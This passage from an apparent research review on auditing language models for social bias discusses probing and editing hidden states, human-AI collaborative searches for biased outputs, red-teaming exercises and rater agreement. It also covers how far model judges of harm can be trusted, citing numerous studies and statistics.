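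Gemma's preference also reversed when the prompt stated race. It then accepted 19 per cent of white applicants and 57 per cent of Black applicants, although it had favoured white applicants when only names suggested race. Because the model can use information about race differently in different prompts, an edit that works on one prompt may fail on another.

It is unclear why the edit by Karvonen and Marks carried over so much better. Their models were 6 to 13 times as large as Gemma 2B, and they edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the final token. An experiment that changed one factor at a time could show which matters.

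### Predicting biased answers from hidden states

Even without an intervention, hidden states might help an auditor predict where a model will be biased. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested this with 470 first names and four open models in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They found a gender direction using nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", then measured how far each name's hidden state lay towards the female end. The position also depended on context. Mentioning a mostly female occupation, such as nursing, moved names towards the female end.

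The models then predicted people's occupations from biographies, with each of the 470 names inserted in turn. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified dietitians more often when the biography had a woman's name, and pastors more often when it had a man's.

For each of 28 occupations, An and colleagues compared two correlations. The first was between the model's success and the real-world gender of the names. The second was between the probability the model gave to the right occupation and the names' positions along the gender direction. Across occupations, the two had a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral 7B.

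The internal measure matched the model's behaviour poorly for some occupations. Llama's success at recognising nurses depended strongly on the gender of the name (0.66), but the internal measure was only 0.12. For professors, success hardly depended on gender (0.04), but the internal measure was −0.50. The internal measure uses the probabilities the model gives its answers, so an auditor would still need to run the occupation test to calculate it. An and colleagues did not edit the hidden states, and conclude that predicting bias from them remains difficult.

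*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* compared probe results with the activity of attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from other tokens. In three Qwen models, some clusters of heads attended more to whichever option the model chose, whether the stereotyped one or its opposite. But probes predicted the model's choice about as well in layers with little of this attention as in layers with a lot, so a high probe score did not identify the layers where the heads were most active.

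One likely reason is that each layer adds its results to a running total, so information from one layer remains available to probes in later layers even if those layers don't use it. The study examined only four layers per model, and some data may have leaked between the probes' training and test sets.

The same study tested prompts that told models to think step by step. Llama 3 8B correctly chose "unknown" on BBQ 76 per cent of the time, up from 43, but on a newer benchmark QwQ did so 68 per cent of the time, down from 85. Reasoning made attention more balanced, while most probes remained accurate. The researchers take this as evidence that the underlying bias had not changed. But the probes predicted the model's own answer, including "unknown", so they could remain accurate even if the bias had disappeared.

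*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) showed that a model can behave better while the relevant information becomes easier to extract. The paper studied shortcuts rather than social bias. Versions of BERT had learned to assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. Special training raised accuracy on examples where this shortcut fails from 38.9 to 74.0 per cent. But a probe could then detect the overlap more easily, as measured by the compression of its labels, which rose from 3.2 to 4.9. A model may need to recognise overlap to discount it.

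Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a similar mismatch for gender in BERT. However, they also cite *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022), which found that description length tracked gender bias in tasks better than other internal measures did. An auditor could use description length to decide which models to examine first, but its correlation with biased behaviour does not show that a model uses the gender information.

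Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found much less gender information in BERT and similar models after training them to predict occupations. They suggest that any remaining bias may come from the new classifier added on top of the model. An auditor who examined only the hidden states would miss bias from that classifier.

### Interpreting a successful or failed edit

If removing a direction closes a gap between groups and removing random directions does not, something along that direction was influencing the decisions. A probe alone cannot show this influence. The auditor must still determine what the direction represents, since one that separates Connor from Lakesha might also carry information about social class. The college test by Karvonen and Marks makes race a more plausible explanation, because the edit also worked when colleges rather than names signaled race. They acknowledge that the colleges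 may also differ in prestige and academic focus.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. The model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy that the edit missed. Later layers can also recompute gender from the name, which is still in the text. Editing every layer makes this less likely but can do more damage.

Belrose and colleagues measured this damage by removing information about parts of speech from every layer of Llama 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, while random removal left it at 0.69. An auditor using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

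Steering a model along a direction can change its decision, but this doesn't show that the direction normally affects the decision, especially if steering moves hidden states outside their usual range. Removing the direction is the better test of what the model ordinarily relies on. Neither method can show that using the information is unfair, since a user's sex may be relevant to a question about medication.

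An auditor who edits a hiring model should report each group's interview rate before and after the edit. The report should also include results for random edits of the same size, prompts in a different format, and an unrelated test of ability.

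## People searching for biased behaviour with a model's help

An auditor who writes templates or trains a probe has to decide in advance which groups and traits to examine. People who live with a prejudice can point it out when the auditor would have missed it. In 2024 Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asked experts from nine Asian countries which biases worried them most. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the Indian experts named caste, which is not among BBQ's nine categories. The Vietnamese experts named age, but they were concerned about prejudice against the young, while the usual Western concern is prejudice against the old.

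Some auditing tools use a language model to write test prompts because it can produce hundreds more quickly than a person can. A person decides what to test and picks out replies that look wrong. How serious those replies are has to be assessed separately.

### One cycle of the search

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chat model writes weaker reference letters for women than for men. "Weaker" is too vague to test, so the auditor predicts that letters for women will contain more hedges, such as "I believe she could", and leave out more of the candidate's achievements.

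An auditor asks an assisting model to write ten requests that a manager might plausibly send, each with one version about Emily and one about James. In one pair, Emily has managed a team and James has not, so the auditor edits the request to give them the same record. Another request asks how Emily's strengths differ from a man's. The auditor deletes it because it forces the model to contrast the sexes. *The Bias that Lies Beneath*, by Babonnaud, Delouche and Lahlouh, includes a prompt with the same fault, which asks a model to complete "Men fear ..., whereas women fear ...". Another of the paper's three techniques avoids this problem by asking for a description of a successful entrepreneur called Jordan, then a description of one called Abdelkader with the same career.

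The auditor sends the nine remaining pairs to the model under audit, several times each. Suppose Emily's letters are weaker in only two pairs, and the candidates in both have taken parental leave. The auditor now suspects, more narrowly, that the model hedges about mothers. The next round uses four versions of each request, for a woman and a man, each with and without leave. If the model hedges about everyone who took leave, it is reacting to the leave and not to the candidate's sex. If it hedges only about mothers, leave alone doesn't explain the hedging, and the auditor has more reason to suspect bias against mothers.

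Because each round builds on earlier failures, the auditor's folders fill up with failures. From forty weak letters after five rounds, the auditor could not infer how often managers get weak letters in practice. As with any repeated search, the auditor has to confirm the finding on fresh prompts. To estimate a rate, the auditor must also make those prompts resemble the ones managers actually send.

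### AdaTest++

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) describe AdaTest++, an early tool for this kind of search, in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. They adapted it from AdaTest, in which a language model proposed tests similar to those a person had already saved. AdaTest users could not direct the model's search, so AdaTest++ let them ask for tests in plain English. It also displayed their test folders as a tree, with the number of passes and failures in each, and let them mark a result "not sure".

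To learn how experts search, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers audit a program that labels text as positive or negative. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They started from what they already knew, such as common stereotypes about religion. When the program failed a test, they guessed why and checked their guess. One found that the program rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misread other sentences that begin with good news and end with bad. Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five fill-in-the-blank prompts, including one for requesting a test in a chosen style about a chosen subject.

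Six employees of a large technology company then used the finished tool for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity bias in Microsoft's Azure sentiment software, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering program that ran on GPT-3. On average, each person in the Azure group saved about 28 failures, only about six of which they had written themselves. For example, the software rated a sentence about a man born into a wealthy family as positive, but rated the same sentence as negative when "poor" replaced "wealthy".

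Some of the failures are not convincing evidence of bias. Being born poor is a misfortune, so a negative rating is defensible. Rastogi and colleagues also count GPT-3's answer that the best band was probably Radiohead as an allocational harm, although nobody gains or loses a job, a loan or anything similar from it.

The people and the model showed different strengths. People drew on personal experience and could apply an idea from one subject to another. After the software gave a negative rating to a sentence about a woman who helps homeless people, one participant wrote "He teaches programming to homeless kids" to see whether the problem extended to sentences about IT work. The model supplied many variations, and some of its suggestions exposed failures that gave people new ideas.

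People also tended to look for evidence that they were right. One participant who suspected bias against Mormons asked for sentences that showed such bias, but not for neutral sentences about Mormons. Without those, the insult, rather than the group, could explain a negative rating. Two participants who thought GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it got right.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that people and a model find more failures together than either would alone. Participants found 0.83 failures a minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 reported for the original AdaTest. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the earlier test was easier, because its users received a specific topic and some tests to start from. Because of this difference, comparing the two rates cannot show whether the new features helped.

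### Searching with and without suggestions

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, made part of the missing comparison. They had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. About half the students had the help first. The AI help consisted of suggested prompts, a program that pointed out possible failures in the replies, and another that drafted reports. Bias was only one of eight types of failure, so the results are about searching for failures in general.

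On average, 4.0 per cent of a student's prompts succeeded without help and 14.2 per cent with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes either way. Each student tried 3.3 strategies on average with help and 2.5 without, but the class had already tried every strategy and tested for every type of failure without help. The suggestions gave more students ideas that the class already had, which would be more useful to an auditor working alone than to one with 70 volunteers.

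Part of the rise in successes may not be real. The students decided for themselves whether a prompt had succeeded, and in the assisted session they could first read a program's verdict. The program reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the help may have changed how students interpreted the replies as well as what they found.

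The suggestions also influenced what students thought to test. Twenty-four said they helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, but six described being drawn towards the assistant's style, and 33 of the 71 used only suggested prompts. A specialist whom Park and colleagues interviewed warned that generated prompts can "converge upon averages". The assistant and the shopping program both ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots. For half the participants in the AdaTest++ study, GPT-3 was both the assistant and the target. In an audit for bias, an assistant that has learned a stereotype as ordinary fact may never suggest testing it.

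### WeAudit and its users

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people searching for biased behaviour without a model's help in *WeAudit*. The participants audited Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but the search problem is much the same for text. The researchers first observed 11 members of the public, aged 18 to 80, and interviewed seven industry practitioners. They then built a website where users could compare the results of two prompts, read examples from experts, see which topics others had covered and report what they found. Forty-five university students used it and submitted 164 reports.

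Comparison helped the students notice problems, and about three-quarters of the reports compared different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with images of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Similarly, lukewarm praise in a reference letter may look normal until the reader sees the praise another candidate received.

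The students mostly looked for kinds of bias that researchers already study. Race and gender accounted for 69 per cent of the labels they used for affected groups, even though the website highlighted neglected topics. The examples they read also influenced what they reported. One student read about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, then immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Students who read more examples filed more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but some of those reports were close variations on the examples. More motivated students may also have both read more examples and filed more reports.

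Ten practitioners who reviewed the website and its reports said that they could use such findings in their work. They were imagining this for someone else's product, so it is still unclear whether the reports would lead to repairs. Most also questioned how to pay searchers fairly. Students explored about five sets of prompts for every report they filed, so paying by the report would leave much of the work unpaid. If people were paid by the hour, some might only pretend to search.

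The work can also be distressing, because people may have to read abuse about their own group or invent situations that provoke it. Deng and colleagues recruited students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version, but this limits what the study can show about the people whose experience the method is meant to draw on.

### How a model treats the person asking

A reference letter describes a third person, but a model can also treat its own users differently. A woman who asks how to negotiate her salary might get more timid advice than a man would. She couldn't tell, because she would see only her own reply.

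Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, propose a method called situated interaction auditing. The auditor keeps the request the same and changes only what it reveals about the user, through a name, a way of writing or a statement such as "I go to church". The auditor then compares the replies on measures chosen in advance, such as hedging, the information included or the salary recommended.

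Abeliuk and colleagues tried the method with invented users. Each request for advice was in Spanish and began with a Chilean name that suggested the user's gender and, in some cases, social class. Across nine subjects and three models, most differences were small. The clearest were in advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini's language was 0.48 standard deviations more positive for users with high-status names. Qwen 2.5's language was 0.37 standard deviations more positive for users with low-status names, and the newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. Because the researchers did not correct for testing so many subjects, models and measures, some of the weaker results could be due to chance.

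No real users took part, so the study does not show whether people can detect such treatment themselves. They could still help start the search. For example, a job seeker might notice that a chatbot's advice seems condescending, and an auditor could then send the same request under other names to see whether everyone gets that advice. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend involving affected communities in choosing which signals to test and in interpreting the results.

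### Bias bounties and official exercises

In a bias bounty, a company invites outsiders to report biased behaviour, much as software firms invite reports of security flaws. Twitter held one in 2021 for the program that cropped users' images. At a red-teaming event, people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies at one such event, held at the hacking conference DEF CON, but the results that Park and colleagues mention concern evaded safeguards and instructions for illegal acts, not social bias.

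Singapore's exercise in November 2024 focused specifically on bias. IMDA brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to test four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, in English and in their own languages. It told them to write as ordinary users would. The experts flagged 2,209 replies, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly effective at drawing out biased replies. In one Hindi exchange, the user asked where in India a neighbour who cooked smelly food came from, and the model answered "Uttar Pradesh".

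The exercise shows that ordinary-looking questions can produce cultural bias, but not how often they do, although IMDA concludes that such bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. Participants submitted only replies that they thought were biased, so the 60 per cent acceptance rate measures how often annotators agreed with them. Of the accepted failures, 86 per cent took only one prompt, partly because a failure after one prompt earned three points and a failure after three prompts earned one.

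Some of the questions were also leading. The one about the neighbour required a one-word answer, which left the model little room to object. IMDA acknowledges that when a prompt asks which of two groups is more likely to commit a crime, the model may choose the group mentioned first. Reversing the order would test this. The results can't be used to rank the four models either, because participants gave them different prompts.

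Prompts in regional languages produced 69 per cent of the accepted failures. Weaker safeguards in those languages could explain this, but so could the participants' greater fluency in them, or the use of different annotators for the English and regional-language replies. Repeating the exercise with the same prompts in each language would have helped to separate these explanations, but the next exercise instead tested whether applications leak data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

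### Testing human steering against automated search

None of these studies shows that a search steered by people finds more bias than an automated one. Park and colleagues compared people with and without a model's help, but had no group in which the model searched alone. Automated search is a strong alternative, since GPT-5.4 wrote and revised the scenarios itself for the atlas by Alexander and colleagues, and the search produced hundreds of candidate biases.

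A fair experiment comparing people who search with a model's help against an automated search would give both methods the same budget, including the cost of people's time. Rastogi and colleagues gave each participant a $50 voucher for an hour's work. At that rate, an automated search costing one cent per prompt should get 5,000 extra prompts for each hour a person spends. Both methods should search the same version of the same model, with the same settings and any hidden instructions unchanged. Judges should then assess the replies without knowing which method found them.

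The researchers should count distinct failures that reappear on new prompts, since a program could otherwise score highest by producing a thousand variations on one stereotype about nurses. They should also report which failures only one method found. An automated search might find more failures in total but miss a caste insult that an Indian participant would recognise. A fair test of human steering should therefore include participants from the groups the audit is meant to protect.

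## People and models as judges of harm

A search for biased behaviour turns up many replies that may be biased, and somebody has to decide which ones are and how much they matter. People or a language model can do this, the model far more cheaply. Both have stereotypes of their own, so the auditor needs a way to check how far to trust their judgements.

### What reviewers do and how to measure their agreement

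An auditor can ask reviewers to label replies, rate them or compare them. A label assigns a category. For example, crowd workers labelled pairs of words as stereotyped or not for Bolukbasi and colleagues. A rating places a reply on a scale, such as from 0 for harmless to 100 for extremely harmful. It captures degree, but one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. In a comparison, the reviewer picks the worse of two replies. Reviewers don't have to interpret a scale the same way, but they have to pick a reply even if both are harmless, so comparisons can rank replies but not count the harmful ones.

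The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies that two reviewers label the same way. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other.

| | Ben: biased | Ben: not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: biased | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Anna: not biased | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies, which sounds good. But each of them calls 20 per cent of replies biased. If they handed out labels at random at that rate, both would choose "biased" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would choose "not biased" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68 per cent of replies by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which uses it to compare model judges with people, gives the formula:

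kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Anna and Ben, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is low because they agreed on only 10 of the 30 replies that at least one of them called biased. If each had called half the replies biased, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Because kappa depends on how common bias is in the sample, an auditor should publish the whole table with it.

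Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more reviewers who sort items into categories. For numerical ratings, researchers usually report a correlation, which ignores any constant difference between judges. If one judge's scores were always 20 points higher than another's, their correlation would still be 1.

### Careless reviewers, vague questions and real disagreement

Low agreement can mean that reviewers were careless, that the question was vague or that people hold different values. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, took unusual care to rule out carelessness. They had native speakers label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not, with the same three people labelling every comment in a dialect. All three agreed on 65.9 per cent of comments. Pairs of reviewers therefore agreed on about 77 per cent of comments on average,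 compared with 51 per cent expected by chance, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53.

To catch careless work, the researchers hid 450 comments with clear answers among the others. The reviewers labelled 98.3 per cent of these correctly on average. They also saw 96 comments a second time in a later batch and repeated their earlier label 93.4 per cent of the time. If they had differed only through random slips, any two reviewers should have agreed with each other about as often as one reviewer agreed with their own earlier labels. Reviewers agreed with each other only 77 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of the disagreement had another cause, although some reviewers may have remembered the repeated comments.

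A vague question is harder to rule out as a cause of the disagreement. The reviewers had a guide with eight types of sexism, five types of comment that mention women without being sexist, and pairs of similar comments with different answers. Even so, one Moroccan reviewer called 33 per cent of comments sexist and another 55 per cent. They may have read the guide differently in borderline cases, which the hidden comments did not test, or read it the same way but disagreed about what demeans women.

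An auditor could find out why reviewers disagree by asking them to explain their labels on the disputed items. If they understood "demean" differently, a clearer guide and a second round of labelling should raise agreement. If they have different beliefs about men and women, it would be better to recruit more reviewers and report how they divided, because a stricter guide would only teach them to give the auditor's answer. Careless reviewers need more training or replacement, but an auditor should identify them by their errors on clear items. Removing people because they often disagree with the others would also remove reviewers who sincerely hold a different view.

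### A crowd ranks the atlas's cases

Alexander and colleagues screened thousands of simulated choices for differences between groups, then asked 500 US adults which cases in their atlas most deserved attention. They recruited the adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them 306 cases in pairs. Each case came with a short description of its largest difference between groups, and participants clicked the one in each pair that they thought should have priority in a review of AI bias. In August 2026, 199 people made 10 comparisons each and explained their choices. In October, another 301 people made 20 each without explanations, for a total of 8,010 comparisons.

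The researchers showed 30 of the pairs to many different people. Two participants who judged the same pair chose the same case only 52.9 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 51.0 to 55.1). Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time, so kappa is about 0.06.

People can share a preference even when their agreement is this low. If a share p of people prefers one case to another, two people picked at random make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A split of about 62 to 38 on every pair would therefore produce the same agreement of 0.529. One person's choice is weak evidence of a preference that slight, but each case appeared in about 50 comparisons or more.

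To combine the comparisons, Alexander and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a priority score s:

P(case i is chosen over case j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The model finds the scores that best fit all the choices, so a win over a high-scoring case counts for more than a win over a low-scoring one. Thirty-six cases ranked reliably higher than average and 34 reliably lower. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, an average of 17 cases stood out, so chance could account for about a quarter of the 70 cases.

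Participants gave higher priority to cases with higher stakes and to those where everyone in a group made the same choice. The highest-priority case was set in a waiting room before a job interview. Thirteen of the 20 Pacific Islander personas joined the other applicants' conversation, but none of the white or Asian personas did. The lowest-priority case was about whether to read a child some extra facts at the end of a bedtime story.

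The size of the disparity mattered only for political ideology, where its correlation with priority was 0.26, compared with 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity. With 102 cases of each kind, this difference could plausibly be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who ranked cases by the size of the disparity would get a very different order from the public's.

### When participants share the stereotype

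Eighty-eight of the participants gave 451 usable written explanations of their choices. About a quarter of them treated the simulated choices as evidence about real groups, although the instructions had said these were simulated. Participants objected to some differences as stereotypes and to others as arbitrary or unbelievable. In 28 explanations, however, they set a difference aside because it seemed realistic.

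In one scenario, a stranger tries the handle of the front door. Sixteen of the 20 female personas set off a siren, compared with 3 of the 20 male ones. One participant complained that the AI had made women seem frightened, while another thought the choice suited a woman. Participants also questioned results for contradicting a stereotype. When male personas called their children's caregivers more often than female personas did, one participant doubted the numbers, saying that women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

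Cases about gender identity ranked lowest overall, even when a group's choices were unanimous. One case, in which all 20 non-binary personas made their own name tag for a class instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306. GPT-5.4 repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as anxious for privacy, and many participants found that believable. A few rejected the idea of non-binary identity altogether. Alexander and colleagues do not claim to know why these cases ranked so low. An auditor who discarded the lowest-ranked cases would lose much of the evidence that the model portrays non-binary people as all alike.

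Alexander and colleagues recommend using such rankings to decide what to investigate, not whether a disparity is harmful. They suggest publishing conflicting interpretations beside the ranking and recruiting people from the groups the cases portray. They also suggest asking participants whether group identity is a legitimate reason for a choice, for example whether they would want an AI agent to make decisions for them based on their race.

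The sample does not represent the American public. Of the participants, 54 per cent were white, 55 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, 45 per cent were liberal or very liberal, and 23 per cent were conservative or very conservative. The explanations cover only a third of the cases. Participants had to choose a case each time, so a low rank does not mean that they considered the case harmless.

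The study also cannot show why agreement was so low. It had no attention checks apart from Prolific's flag for exceptionally fast work, and in October participants spent about half a minute on each comparison, including reading both cases. The question did not define "priority", so one person could judge by danger and another by how many people a situation affects. Real disagreement also played some part, since participants gave opposing interpretations of 31 cases.

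### How reviewers' identities and attitudes affect their labels

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm in general, had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests and collected information about the raters, including their politics, education, moral values and experience of abuse online.

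People who used social media more often, or had seen more abuse online, tended to rate requests as more harmful. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings. Race alone did not help to predict the ratings, but it slightly changed how strongly people reacted to some kinds of harm, such as harm to children. The content of the requests explained 27.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits.

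Race mattered more in a study of tweets. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for a Black reviewer as for a white one, and 0.46 times as high for a Latino reviewer. If a white reviewer had a 30 per cent chance of labelling a tweet sexist, these ratios would imply about 70 per cent for a Black reviewer and 16 per cent for a Latino one. The reviewers' gender made no significant difference, but *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which looked for the groups behind polarised labels in several datasets, found that gender and ethnicity both contributed consistently to the polarisation.

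The effect of identity therefore seems to depend on the question and on who takes part. Even in the study of tweets, demographics were not the main source of variation. An auditor should recruit a varied panel, but cannot assume that one woman or one Black reviewer will share the views of other women or other Black reviewers.

### One standard or several

Researchers often keep only the majority label, which hides whether two of three reviewers called a comment sexist or all three did. The choice of rule can change a finding considerably. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, the share of comments counted as sexist rises from 24.3 per cent if all three reviewers must agree to 42.3 per cent if at least two must, and to 58.4 per cent if one is enough. Each panel of reviewers had two men and one woman, so under majority rule the men could outvote the woman on whether a comment was sexist towards women.

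Li and colleagues give another reason to keep individual ratings. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of one person's ratings, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 19.6 points out of 100. When it was given average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points. Much of the disagreement must therefore be consistent enough to predict. But some of it may come from how people use the scale, since a model could improve its predictions just by learning that one person gives high ratings to everything.

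There is also a good case for a single standard. A company's filter must either block a comment or allow it, even when reviewers disagree. Users can challenge a written rule more easily than a shifting balance of opinion. If a reviewer accepts a portrayal because they believe the stereotype in it, counting their label as a legitimate view of harm could defeat the purpose of the audit.

An auditor can largely satisfy both sides by keeping every reviewer's label, then applying a rule chosen in advance. A recruitment firm might investigate any reply that one reviewer in five finds demeaning, but change its product only if a majority agrees. Models are not yet a good substitute for human labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained some models on the share of reviewers who called each comment sexist. This brought the models' predictions closer to people's labels on disputed comments, but moved them further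 away on unanimous ones. The models still could not reliably predict which comments people would dispute.

### OpenAI's study of users' names

Few auditors can pay people to read hundreds of thousands of replies. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an early large study of how ChatGPT treats its users, OpenAI researchers (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used a model for most of the reading. They took requests from real conversations and generated replies as if the user had a different name. ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory of earlier conversations or from the user's saved instructions.

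One request was for 5 simple projects for "ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT interpreted it differently depending on whether the user was called Ashley or Anthony. The difference disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of "5".

GPT-4o acted as the judge, reading a request and two replies and deciding whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers told it which reply had gone to which group, and it called nearly any difference harmful. It often contradicted itself by calling the same difference harmful when they swapped the groups. They then hid the groups, so that GPT-4o had to work out which reply would fit the stereotype. They also presented each pair in both orders, in case it favoured the first reply.

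Replies vary by chance, so a single stereotyped pair proves little. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

net score = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose Ashley gets childcare projects half the time, Anthony gets them a tenth of the time, and both get engineering projects the rest of the time. The pair fits the stereotype with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and reverses it with probability 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The score is the difference, 0.40. If both names got childcare projects half the time, the score would be zero.

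On randomly chosen requests, the net score for gender was below 0.1 per cent for all six models. The score was highest for open-ended writing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored above 2 per cent when writing stories.

To check the judge, the researchers asked people on Prolific to rate some of the same kinds of pairs, drawn from public conversations to protect users' privacy. They balanced the raters by gender for the gender pairs and by race for the racial pairs. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the average human rating.

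| Judge | Gender | Asian–white | Black–white | Hispanic–white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's judgments matched people's well on gender but poorly on stereotypes about Hispanic users. Eloundou and colleagues say that models from other companies did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. This is true of most of the comparisons, but Llama's correlation with people's judgments for Hispanic users was twice as high as GPT-4o's. The study's low scores for racial bias are therefore less trustworthy than its scores for gender, because GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people would notice.

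The judge, GPT-4o, also differed from people on style. Its ratings of which of two replies used simpler language had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings. In one pair of grammar corrections, GPT-4o rated the first as simpler with complete certainty, while 55 per cent of people chose the second. It also rated replies to women's names as simpler slightly more often than replies to men's, a difference that people might not notice.

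Even the strong result for gender calls for some caution, because the researchers chose 50 pairs that covered the full range of GPT-4o's scores, from strongly stereotyped to strongly reversed. Nearly all ordinary pairs score close to zero, so a random sample would tend to produce a lower correlation.

### How well newer judges match people

Later studies have found anything from weak to strong agreement between models and people. In *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark of bias about disability, three models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two model judges with the majority view of four people on 100 stories about men and women. The judges matched people on 82 and 86 per cent of stories when deciding which character had the higher status, but on only about 70 per cent when deciding who the main character was. An auditor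 should therefore check a judge separately on each question.

Abeliuk and colleagues tested whether chatbots advise users differently depending on the users' names. The scores from their model judge had a correlation with the average human score of 0.56 for how technical a reply was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. The model agreed with that average more closely than people agreed with one another. But averaging removes some of the individual raters' errors, so this does not show that the model is a better judge than a person. If any two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.40, another equally good rater would have a correlation of about 0.52 with the average of three. A fair test would compare both the model and a person with the average of other people's ratings.

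A model judge can also err in one direction. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people's scores followed the same trend as the judge's but over a narrower range. People saw more bias than the judge in the replies it scored low, and slightly less in those it scored high. A finding that depends on the judge's very low scores could therefore understate bias.

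Overall accuracy can hide such differences. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with AraBERT, a smaller model trained on their labels. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and AraBERT 0.77 on a measure that gives equal weight to sexist and non-sexist comments. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments, including religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while AraBERT missed implied sexism. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged fewer harmless comments when it used the same definition as the human reviewers, but still too many. An audit with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge could therefore exaggerate sexism in religious discussions, and one with AraBERT could overlook condescending praise.

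A test that contains only biased scenarios cannot detect over-flagging, because a judge that always answered "biased" would get a perfect score. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) tested 12 models on scenarios that were all supposed to be biased, based on datasets that people had labelled for bias. DeepSeek-R1 called 3 per cent of the scenarios unbiased, and Llama 3.1 8B called 33 per cent unbiased. Larger models did not always do better. The models missed bias more often when the question sounded positive or neutral, such as who was teaching someone to use a phone.

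### When the judge shares the stereotype

Suppose a chatbot suggests construction work to people who write in African American English and journalism to people who write in Standard American English. A model used to judge these suggestions may rate both as sensible and report no bias if it has learned the same association. It is less likely to detect a stereotype the more closely its own associations match the chatbot's.

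Direct evidence shows that models bring stereotypes to this work. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on similar texts with different names or dialects. Eighteen rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. Models rated texts with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident and less sociable. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that the amount of evidence models needed to call a comment hateful depended on which group it targeted. The models differed most clearly on comments about Black people, where some were too lenient and others too strict by the study's standard.

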